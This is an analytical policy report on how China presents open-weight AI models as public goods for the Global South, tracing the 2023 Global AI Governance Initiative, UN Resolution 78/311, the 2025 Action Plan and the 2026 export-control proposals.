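# Open-source AI in China's diplomacy toward the Global South

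## Open models, public goods and China's AI diplomacy: the background

Since October 2023, the Chinese government has said that every country has an equal right to develop and use artificial intelligence, and has presented openly released models as one way for poorer countries to obtain it. It addresses this message mainly to the Global South, a diplomatic term for developing countries, among which China includes itself. Chinese companies supply the models. In the Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models for anyone to download, including the technology group Alibaba and the start-up DeepSeek. China's foreign ministry said in July 2026 that it uses such models to lower costs for developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive,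 beneficial AI* (2026).

The Chinese government is also deciding which AI technologies to keep at home. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. That October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which also recounted the Reuters report. China's promise of openness abroad may make such limits harder to impose. Or the promise may be too loose to constrain the government, with commercial and strategic interests driving its decisions.

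### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust billions of weights in small steps so that the model better predicts its training text. A fairly short program then combines the weights with a user's input to compute an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell only the output, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's machines. The customer then depends on the developer's prices and rules, and on its willingness to keep serving the customer's country.

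Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without any connection to the developer, adapt it to new uses and, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, keep control of their own data. A health ministry could train the model further on records in a local language without sending them abroad. Holders can also misuse the model by training away the refusals that the developer built in, and the developer won't see the requests that follow.

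A developer cannot undo the release of an open model. It can take down the download page, but the copies on other people's disks remain and can be copied again, and no one has a list of who holds them. Licences mostly reinforce this. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences allow redistribution, and Apache 2.0 makes its copyright permission irrevocable. China's commerce ministry has accepted this in its own proposals, telling reporters in answers published by Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that it intended to leave technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers outside export control.

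So a government that wants to control weights has to act before release. Afterwards it can still influence later releases, which matters because models become outdated within months. A country that builds its public services on a Chinese model released in 2026 can keep using it indefinitely, but has no guarantee of getting its 2027 successor.

"Open" also covers a range of practices. Many specialists use "open source" only for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, which few developers provide. A model is *open-weight* if only its weights are free to download, so users can modify it but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Chinese officials call released models in general 开源 ("open source"), though most are only open-weight. Licence terms also vary. In 2024 Alibaba limited two sizes of its Qwen 2.5 model to research, and DeepSeek's licence for V3 restricted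 redistribution and large-scale commercial use. When Chinese officials promise to support open source, it is therefore unclear how much developers would have to release, and on what terms, to fulfil that promise.

### Public goods in economics and in diplomacy

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A good that meets the first condition but not the second, such as a subscription television channel, is a club good, available only to members.

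Model weights are always non-rival, because copying them costs almost nothing and a copy running in Nairobi takes nothing away from one in Shanghai. Whether they are also non-excludable depends on the developer. Developers can easily restrict access to unreleased weights, and closed-model businesses depend on doing so. Once they publish the weights, they can no longer keep others from obtaining them. A released model is therefore close to a pure public good, licence terms aside, but each release covers only one version, and the developer must decide again whether to release the next.

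Someone must also pay for the training, and economic theory predicts that a good will be undersupplied if its maker cannot charge for it. Chinese developers have released models anyway, and Meinhardt and colleagues pointed to two reasons: standing among researchers and pressure from free competitors. Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, gave way in June 2025 and released its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues doubted, though, that anyone had yet found a lasting way to earn income from adoption, and they saw no guarantee that state support would continue. If either the income or the state support fell short, developers could stop releasing models even if officials kept their promises.

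The resources needed to run a model are not public goods. A chip that is busy with one user's request cannot serve another, and its owner can refuse access. Governments can also restrict access, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models. Electricity and skilled engineers are scarce in the same way. On 13 August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Lv, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, 2026). By the usual naming convention, the model has 2.4 trillion weights, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, likened using open-weight models to building one's own house instead of renting, but users must still pay for the computing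 power to run them.

Chinese diplomacy uses "international public good" more loosely, to mean something that a state provides for the world. President Xi Jinping used the phrase this way on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai. In his speech, published in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he described China as a steady provider of such goods in AI. He listed a UN resolution on capacity-building (help with the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions that a country needs for AI), a plan on the same subject, a cooperation initiative and the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but no AI models. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. Like chips, these places are rival goods, since one person's use of them leaves fewer for others.

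A year earlier, Chinese diplomats had used the phrase for the technology itself. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". China can provide training, warning systems and institutions as public goods without releasing its best model weights, but withholding those weights is much harder to reconcile with the claim that AI itself is a public good.

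### The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

The founding text of this diplomacy is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within days, China's ambassador forwarded it to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The initiative is a set of suggestions that no other state signed, and it creates no legal duties.

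In the English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the Chinese government declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It called for global collaboration to share knowledge and to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". It also objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to barriers that states or companies raise through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

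In the bilingual text that circulated as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Chinese wording is softer than the English. The Chinese uses 鼓励 ("encourage") for open-sourcing, where the English uses "call for". The Chinese also opposes only *malicious* (恶意) obstruction of other countries' AI development and *malicious* disruption of the supply chain, while the English omits the adjective. An official defending a restriction on safety grounds could argue from the Chinese text that China had only encouraged release and had never opposed limits imposed in good faith. A diplomat from a developing country who relied on the English would have the stronger case that China had called for release and opposed such limits.

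Elsewhere in the Initiative, the government backed a system for testing and managing AI according to its level of risk, and demanded that AI stay under human control. It also wanted joint action against misuse by terrorists and organized criminals, and supported discussion within the UN of an international institution to govern AI. The founding text therefore already contained arguments for restricting a dangerous model.

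The date also affects how much can be read into the open-source clause. In 2023 China was asking for openness at least as much as offering it. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), an article in a state-run newspaper, contrasted the Initiative with an American "blockade", so the Initiative was aimed first at restrictions imposed by others. Many Chinese laboratories had begun by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. The clause now applies to China's own models. By September 2025, models derived from Chinese ones made up 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, according to the Stanford brief.

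### Who speaks for China

Four bodies with different roles matter most here. The foreign ministry makes the promises to other governments, and it speaks about AI safety as well as openness. In September 2026, reporters asked its spokesman Guo Jiakun about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development. He answered that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards against loss of control, with the UN as the main channel of governance (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

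The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, administers controls on technology exports and would issue or refuse the permits. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, published a plan for international AI cooperation in July 2026. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the commission also takes part in the MOFCOM-led talks on restricting foreign access. Gradient Flow is a commentator's newsletter, which is weak evidence for a claim about closed meetings.

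China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, deals with AI safety. Under its guidance, the national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself and asks whether its speed and direction might escape human control.

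The ministry that promises openness therefore does not issue the permits. But MOFCOM used the same language as the diplomats when it explained its October proposals. It said it supported open source and capacity-building in the Global South, and offered to make it easier to export technology that WAICO members need for joint work. That last benefit is a club good, limited to members, although China invites other countries to join. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) had described WAICO as a step toward making AI a public good for all.

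China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement in November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The main events up to December 2026 are as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | Global Times |
| 1 July 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts Resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, which China proposed | Xi |
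| September 2024 | China publishes its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | Xi |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases the weights of R1 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| 26 July 2025 | WAIC publishes the Global AI Governance Action Plan | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| June–July 2026 | Officials discuss limits on foreign access to advanced models | Gradient Flow, AsiaOne |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 states sign the agreement founding WAICO | Xinhua |
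| 13 August 2026 | Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Lv |
| September 2026 | China and the United States set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI | AsiaOne |
| 16 October 2026 | MOFCOM and the science ministry propose new export controls in Announcement No. 48 | Xinhua |
| 6 November 2026 | China ratifies the WAICO agreement | Xinhua |
| 15 November 2026 | Public consultation on the export proposals closes | AsiaOne |

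### Four things China might do

China's government could choose from at least four policies, and its promises affect each one differently, so asking whether the promises "limit" China is too vague.

China could let companies keep releasing their models freely. This would fit the 2023 Initiative's call to make AI available under open-source terms. But free release also suits companies that want users abroad, so its continuation would be weak evidence that the promise influences policy.

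China could require developers at home to get a permit before publishing model weights. The October 2026 draft would make licences for open-sourcing AI technology automatic, granted more or less on filing, and a government that approves releases the same day can plausibly claim to encourage them. That claim would be less plausible if permits were slow and officials could refuse them at their discretion, even if the written rule looked similar.

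A third option is to ban some releases outright. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Few developing countries were counting on such models, and China could readily justify the ban by citing the 2023 risk tiers. But a ban that covered the best general-purpose models would withdraw what Chinese diplomats have been offering.

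Finally, China could agree with other states that nobody should release the weights of models above some level of danger. China itself would then be telling governments in the Global South that they could not have certain models. A pact between Beijing and Washington would look like the exclusive groups that China condemned in 2023. Negotiating through the UN would avoid the charge of exclusivity, but it would also give a voice to the states with most to lose from a limit.

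Keeping its promise on open-source AI has mostly served China's own interests so far, so it is hard to tell how much the promise itself affects what China does. Its effect is easier to see when the two conflict, as when officials give up a control they had reason to want and cite the promise as their reason, or when another government quotes China's words back to it and gains something by doing so.

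## The 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. All 193 UN members consented to the text, whereas the 2023 Initiative was China's alone. China had called for open-source release, but the Assembly was more cautious, noting that open models have "potential risks" as well as benefits.

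### An American resolution, then a Chinese one

Three months earlier, the Assembly had passed its first resolution on AI, led by the United States. The American draft of 11 March 2024, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had 55 sponsors, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, but not China. According to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024), a senior American official said its aim was to manage the risks of AI "so that we can seize its benefits", with human rights at the centre. China became a co-sponsor before the Assembly adopted the text on 21 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called this a rare diplomatic victory for the United States.

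The American draft from March encouraged testing before deployment and labels for AI-generated content, and it called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Help for developing countries was one of its many themes and the focus of China's own resolution. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described the two texts as complementary and the American one as "more general".

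China tabled its draft on 25 June with 27 other sponsors, listed in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024). None was a Western country, and only four (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) had also been among the first sponsors of the American draft. Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post article *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* that more than 140 countries, including the United States, had joined within a week.

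*China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions four rounds of consultations among member states, as well as bilateral talks. These must have settled the wording before China tabled the draft, because the Assembly adopted it unchanged. Comparing the draft with the adopted text therefore cannot show which clauses China wanted and which it conceded. Nate Evans, spokesperson for the US mission, said the day after adoption that the negotiations had produced a text in line with the approach of the US resolution of March. The wording partly supports this, since both resolutions begin by resolving to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides" and ask for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems.

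The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that nobody objected when the chair put it forward. Xinhua wrote of more than 140 countries "saying yes", but that is the number of co-sponsors. The other 50 or so governments stayed silent, which committed them to nothing because the resolution is not binding. The Assembly passed three other resolutions the same way that day, according to the UN's *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, creating a World Fair Play Day, a World Kiswahili Language Day and a World Conjoined Twins Day.

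The resolution is a recommendation, so no government could take China or the United States to court for ignoring it. Such resolutions still have some use in later negotiations, because diplomats like to reuse wording that everyone has already accepted, and a state that objects to it has to explain why it agreed the first time.

### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) has a long preamble followed by 15 numbered paragraphs, which divide the requests as follows.

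| Paragraphs | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Assembly's members together | Bridge the AI divide and cooperate more on capacity-building in developing countries |
| 2 | Member states and the international community | Put AI into national development plans; increase finance and technical help |
| 3–4 | Member states and the international community | Respect international law and human rights; widen access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills |
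| 5 | Member states, developed ones in particular | Train people, share knowledge, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology |
| 6 | The international community | Provide a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment |
| 7 | Member states | Consider the benefits and risks of open-source AI; protect languages; counter bias; enable fair competition |
| 8 | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Remove barriers that face women, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples and remote communities, among others |
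| 9–11 | UN agencies, development banks, regional bodies and member states | Offer help within existing mandates, and make use of it |
| 12–14 | The UN system | Coordinate development cooperation and set up voluntary frameworks for AI |
| 15 | The Secretary-General | Report to the 2025–26 session on the difficulties of developing countries |

The resolution entitles developing countries to little. It specifies no amounts of money and creates no fund, and the Secretary-General has to write his report "within existing resources". Paragraph 5 addresses its request to developed countries and to "those developing countries in a position to do so", so China can act as a donor while still counting itself a developing country.

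Paragraph 5 also covers the transfer of technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase meaning that the owner has to consent. The Assembly did not ask companies to stop keeping their model weights on their own servers.

### Open models and their "potential risks"

Open models appear twice in the resolution. In the preamble, the Assembly notes both the "positive benefits of open-source software, open models and open data" in spreading the benefits of AI and their "potential risks". In paragraph 7, it encourages states to consider benefits and risks when they scale up the responsible use of "digital solutions, such as open-source artificial intelligence".

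In UN drafting, "noting" something implies neither approval nor disapproval, and "encourages" is weaker than the "calls upon" of paragraph 6. Paragraph 7 also concerns the *use* of open-source AI, so it applies more to a health ministry choosing software than to a laboratory deciding whether to publish weights. Both passages add "among other methods and business models", which treats paid access to a closed model and a free download as equivalent options. Neither passage defines the risks, so a government could mean terrorists misusing a model, humans losing control of it, or the loss of its own technological lead.

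Paragraph 7 also promotes "digital public goods", the resolution's nearest equivalent to China's talk of public goods. UN bodies use the term for openly licensed software, data and AI models that help development and, as a safety condition, do no harm.

The same caution had appeared in the American draft in March, which encouraged research to "understand, balance and address" the potential benefits and risks of AI for development, including those of scaling up "digital solutions such as open-source artificial intelligence systems". China's paragraph 7 reuses much of this phrase. The Chinese text gave open models more room, with a sentence in its preamble that has no counterpart in the American one, but it kept the balance between benefits and risks. It also reaffirmed the whole March resolution, including its encouragement to test systems before deployment. A government that wanted to evaluate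 powerful models before anyone released their weights could cite both resolutions in support.

Carlos Correa, who heads the South Centre, a Geneva research organization run by developing countries, nevertheless read the resolution as more of a promise. In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (2024), he wrote that the Assembly had "emphasized" the benefits of open models, and called the passage crucial because such models could be essential for developing countries. He also quoted the words about risks but did not discuss what they might permit. This is only one person's view, written in his own name, but his organization advises the governments China wants to win over.

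Chinese diplomats said little about open models when they presented the resolution, and Fu did not mention them in the remarks that Xinhua, ABC News and Razdan reported. In the speech that Xinhua quoted, he told the Assembly that people in most countries had not yet been able to "truly access, use and benefit from AI", and he acknowledged that the technology might pose risks. He told reporters afterwards that the gap between North and South was widening and that the UN was the most inclusive place to govern AI. The English text of the 2023 Initiative gave developing countries more to hold China to than either the resolution or Fu's presentation of it.

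### The "non-discriminatory business environment"

Fu said much more about paragraph 6, in which the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (Zhang, 2024), a report in the state-run newspaper China Daily, includes the phrase in its first sentence. On the day the resolution was adopted, Fu used it to criticize the United States. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. According to ABC News, Fu told reporters that China firmly opposed "these sanctions" and that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

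The rule Fu criticized dealt with investment, but paragraph 6 fits the American export controls on advanced chips at least as well. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips because it is Chinese can reasonably claim discrimination.

The US government has defended both measures on national security grounds, saying they keep American chips and money from strengthening China's military and surveillance. The Treasury was still working on the investment rule when the United States co-sponsored Resolution 78/311, and issued the final version that October. American officials evidently did not think paragraph 6 ruled out either measure, and the text partly supports that reading. The preamble limits the resolution to non-military AI, and paragraph 6 covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. But hospitals and armies can use the same chips. China can describe controls on those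 chips as an attack on civilian development while the United States calls the controls a military precaution, and the resolution offers no way to settle the disagreement.

China could use the same exceptions to restrict its own models. It could say that a model with dangerous abilities was not safe and secure, or that the restriction protected national security. Other countries could also cite paragraph 6 against China, since it applies to the whole international community. When MOFCOM offered in October 2026 to make exports easier for WAICO members' joint work, a country outside the organization could have called the offer discriminatory, in much the same sense that Fu used in 2024.

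The weak wording of paragraph 6 probably helped make consensus possible. China has long objected to technology controls more directly through a separate UN resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The Assembly passed that resolution again in December 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to China Radio International (2026), and China's foreign ministry said that building barriers in science and technology went against what people wanted.

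### The capacity-building plan of September 2024

After the resolution, China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting at UN headquarters on 25 September 2024, which Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024). In his speech there, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024), Wang said the resolution had 143 co-sponsors in the end and announced China's plan to carry it out.

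China's *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) sets five goals: infrastructure, industrial use of AI, education and training, secure and diverse data, and safety. It also lists ten actions for China. China offers to build AI infrastructure and joint laboratories with other countries, cooperate on developing models, and apply AI to health care, farming and poverty reduction. It also offers to help with language data and share its methods for testing and regulating AI.

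Most of these offers are vague. Eight of the ten actions begin with "China is ready to", and none of the eight gives a number or a date. Only the two actions about training use the firmer "will". One promises short and medium-term courses, and the other promises ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. Outsiders can check whether China met that target, but it would be much harder to show that China had broken an offer to be "ready" to build a laboratory.

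Open source comes up once, in the fourth action, in which Chinese AI industries and industrial alliances offer to work with other countries to "build open-source and inclusive AI communities in a responsible manner". The offer comes from industry rather than the government. Because it concerns communities, not models, a company could fulfil it by running a developers' forum or publishing some tools. In his speech, Wang made the offer in China's name but kept the words "in a responsible manner".

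The qualifier "in a responsible manner" is better evidence of Chinese policy than the caution in the resolution. China had to negotiate the resolution with governments that might have insisted on mentioning risks. It wrote the plan alone, so no foreign government made it add the phrase, although officials may simply have copied the tone of the UN text. Nearly a year after the 2023 Initiative, then, the Chinese government was already leaving itself room to decide which kinds of openness were responsible.

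Wang was bolder when he spoke more generally. He called AI "a common asset of humanity" and said that countries should "not erect walls, decouple or discriminate". Taken literally, this would apply to Chinese restrictions as much as American ones. But he also said that China was developing AI that people could monitor, trace and control. Nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model, so the two commitments can conflict, and Wang did not say which should take priority.

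The timing also seems to support the commercial explanation of China's policy. DeepSeek released R1 four months after Wang's speech, when Chinese open-weight models made up a smaller share of the world's derivative models than they did a year later. Chinese companies published their weights even though the plan offered mostly training and cooperation. If the promises had been driving the releases, one might expect the plan to have offered models.

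### The Group of Friends

Wang also proposed a "group of friends" for AI capacity-building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of governments interested in a subject. It can hold meetings and prepare common positions, but it cannot adopt resolutions for the Assembly or spend UN money. China founded the AI group with Zambia, which had been among the first sponsors of both the American and Chinese draft resolutions.

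Representatives of more than 80 countries attended the group's first meeting at UN headquarters in New York on 3 December 2024, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. Fu and Prudence Kaoma, a senior official in Zambia's finance ministry, gave the opening remarks. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* named the United States, Britain and France among those attending, along with Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Egypt. Attending commits a government to very little, so the turnout is better evidence of curiosity than of support for China's position.

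More than 70 countries sent representatives to a second event in May 2025, according to *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), published by one of the hosts, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST). *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2025) shows that the group was still working out its purpose. The month before, China and Zambia had sent questionnaires to UN members and international organizations asking what they expected of the group, and Fu promised regular activities based on the answers. He also reported that since the resolution China had held two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, for more than 180 participants from over 40 countries. He spoke of developing countries' right to develop and use AI on an equal footing, and again did not mention open source.

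### Money, and the end of consensus

The resolution left open who would pay for capacity-building. In September 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General for funding ideas in a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact. He responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which is separate from the report requested in paragraph 15 of Resolution 78/311. As its title indicates, any contributions would be voluntary. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, marks the milestone as completed because the Secretary-General submitted the report, which does not mean that any country has received money. A year later, Secretary-General António Guterres was still saying that the next phase had to turn commitments into practical support, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

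Consensus on AI in the Assembly had also become harder to reach. In November 2026 its Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had proposed the draft, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported. It supported the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI governance. The divided vote suggests that a proposal to limit the release of weights, which would require much more of governments, might not pass without a vote. It does not show that governments had turned against capacity-building, because the draft was on a different subject from the 2024 resolution.

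By 31 July 2026, Fu had added open source to the principles he listed for China's work on global AI governance. He said that day that China would work through the UN on the basis of openness, "open-source cooperation" and shared benefits (China Daily, 2026).

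## The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

In July 2025, a year after the UN resolution, China gave open source a much larger place in its own Global AI Governance Action Plan. WAIC, the Shanghai AI conference, published the plan on 26 July, the same day Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). One of the plan's 13 points is mostly about open source, but none includes a request to release model weights.

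The plan uses "we" without listing any governments. Liu's *A new paradigm* (2025) credited it to "China and global partners" without naming the partners. The Chinese government has since treated the plan as its own. In November 2025 it sent the text to a UN commission on science and technology as part of *Contribution by China* (Government of China, 2025), along with the 2023 Initiative, the 2024 capacity-building plan and a declaration from WAIC 2024. None of these four texts is legally binding.

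Most of the Action Plan's 13 points concern matters other than open source. Points 1 to 3 encourage countries to experiment with AI, remove technology barriers and use AI in industry, health care and farming. Point 4 covers electricity, networks and computing power, and point 5 covers open source. Points 6 to 8 are about data, energy use and technical standards. Point 9 asks public services to lead in adopting reliable AI, and point 10 is about safety. In the last three points, the Action Plan supports the UN as the main channel for governance, asks leading AI countries to help developing ones, and encourages companies and think tanks from different countries to talk to one another. AI models are mentioned only once, in point 10, which asks for data security during "model generation".

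### Open source in point 5

The WAIC declaration of July 2024 praised "the spirit of openness and shared benefit" but did not mention open source. DeepSeek released R1 six months later, and the July 2025 Action Plan included a long paragraph on open source. Officials seem to have been responding to R1's commercial success, although open source had already appeared in the 2023 Initiative.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan first calls for "cross-border open-source communities and secure, reliable open-source platforms". Communities are groups of people who improve shared code or models together on platforms such as Hugging Face. Neither the communities nor the platforms have to include a country's best models. The plan also calls for "open sharing of basic resources" (基础资源), which it does not define. A diplomat from a developing country could argue that this includes general-purpose AI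 models, since the Chinese term for a foundation model, 基础模型, begins with the same word.

The only shared resources that point 5 lists are "technical documentation and API documentation". Companies that sell access to closed models also publish API documentation, because customers need it to use the product. A developer could therefore share both kinds of documentation without releasing its model's weights.

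Point 5 also proposes an "open-source compliance system" (开源合规体系). In the software industry, open-source compliance normally means checking that people who reuse code follow its licence, for example by crediting the original developer. These checks reduce the risk that a ministry or company will be sued for reusing code. But 合规 can mean obeying any rule, so officials could also use the system to check whether a developer had permission to release a model.

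The plan's call for guidelines for open-source communities is similarly ambiguous, because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translated the phrase as "technical safety guidelines", while the newsletter Sinocism translated it as "technical security guidelines". Security guidelines might require a platform to scan uploads for malicious code, whereas safety guidelines might require a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold it if it could. The plan does not specify which meaning is intended, who would write the guidelines or whether they would be binding.

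The plan's most important qualification comes at the end of point 5, which calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" (非敏感技术资源). The qualification appears in both the Chinese and English texts, so it is not a translation error. Again, the plan does not define the term. In practice, each government decides which technologies are sensitive, often through export-control lists. A Chinese official could defend MOFCOM's October 2026 proposals by arguing that the plan promised open flow only for non-sensitive technology.

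The conference launched a separate International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative on the same day, with its own qualifications. According to the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), it promotes "responsible AI" and emphasizes respect for intellectual property. A company could cite either principle as a reason not to release its model weights.

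The English text of the 2023 Initiative called for making AI technologies available "under open-source terms", with no exception for sensitive ones. The 2025 plan is more detailed but narrower. China has not withdrawn the broader 2023 wording, and it sent both texts to the UN commission in November 2025, so other governments can still quote that wording as current Chinese policy.

### A public good, in Chinese and in English

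The official English version of the preamble calls AI an international public good, but the Chinese says only that AI "can also be" (也可以是) one, which Sinocism translated as "can also serve as". The Chinese wording allows that AI may not become a public good, for instance if its owners keep it to themselves. As with the 2023 Initiative, the English is therefore easier to quote against a Chinese restriction.

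By July 2026 there was a third version of the wording. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) quotes Xi's view that AI "should be" an international public good. "Should be" is stronger than "can be" because it makes withholding AI look like a failure, but it doesn't specify what a government has to share.

The Chinese term for "public goods", 公共产品, literally means "public product", and can also describe things that a state makes and distributes. At the WAIC ceremony in 2025, organizers presented MAZU, a Chinese early-warning system for natural hazards, and a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that was meant to supply "international public goods".

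The plan's help for the Global South need not involve open weights. Point 4 aims to "assist the Global South in truly accessing and utilizing AI", which a cheap subscription to a closed model could also do. Point 12 encourages "leading countries in AI" to act, but open models are not among its examples. These include infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, and platforms for recognizing one another's safety assessments. Another example is events that match AI suppliers with buyers, so China was looking for customers as well as offering aid.

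### The safety provisions

Point 10 gives officials more grounds for restricting a model. It calls for "timely risk assessment", a "risk testing and evaluation system" and "categorized and tiered management approaches". The categories could be kinds of use, such as medicine and entertainment, and the tiers could be levels of danger.

Under a tiered system for open models, testers might measure before release how much a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons. Developers could publish the weights of models in the lowest tier immediately. In a middle tier, the regulator might ask for stronger safeguards or a delay. In the highest, it might allow access only through an API, so that the developer could refuse dangerous requests. The Global AI Governance Action Plan does not set out any of these steps and asks countries only to "explore" tiers, but tiers are of little use unless the rules become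 stricter as the danger rises.

Liu welcomed tiered management as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all" regulation. Liu also expected open-source communities to lower technical barriers and give developing countries "a viable path to global AI innovation". A government could combine tiered management with open-source development for most models.

The two aims are harder to combine in tracing how people use AI. Point 10 proposes making "AI services" traceable to prevent misuse, which Liu thought would allow supervision throughout an AI system's life. If officials take "services" literally, the requirement won't cover people who run open-weight models privately. Extending it to every use of a model would prevent developers from releasing weights, since nobody can trace what people do with their own copies.

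The Global AI Governance Action Plan does not repeat the UN resolution's remark about the "potential risks" of open models. The remark was less necessary because a government could use the safety guidelines in point 5 and the tiers in point 10 to justify the same caution.

### What limits the plan would allow

In the plan, China promised to promote openness but did not rule out limiting it. It could therefore withhold one dangerous model and still keep its promise. But if it withheld most of its leading models from other countries year after year, other governments could fairly conclude that it had stopped promoting openness.

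Even the promise to promote openness is rather loose, because many sentences in the Chinese text of the plan begin with a verb and have no subject. One example is 推动开源合规体系建设, "promote the building of an open-source compliance system". The foreign ministry's English version has "we need to promote", an appeal to everyone, while Sinocism's has "we will promote", a commitment. The Chinese allows either translation, and neither makes clear what China itself has to do.

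The table applies the wording to five measures that China might take.

| Measure | Phrase in its favour | Phrase against it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | "risk testing and evaluation system" (point 10) | "lower the thresholds of technological innovation" (point 5) | Well, unless the tests shut out small developers |
| Permits for publishing weights | "open-source compliance system" (point 5) | "reduce and remove technology barriers" (point 2) | Well if permits are quick and predictable, badly if they are not |
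| A ban on releasing models that fail safety tests | "categorized and tiered management approaches" (point 10) | "open sharing of basic resources" (point 5) | Well |
| Keeping the best models at home for commercial or strategic advantage | "non-sensitive technology resources" (point 5) | "an international public good that benefits humanity" (preamble) | Badly, though the exception for sensitive technology offers a defence |
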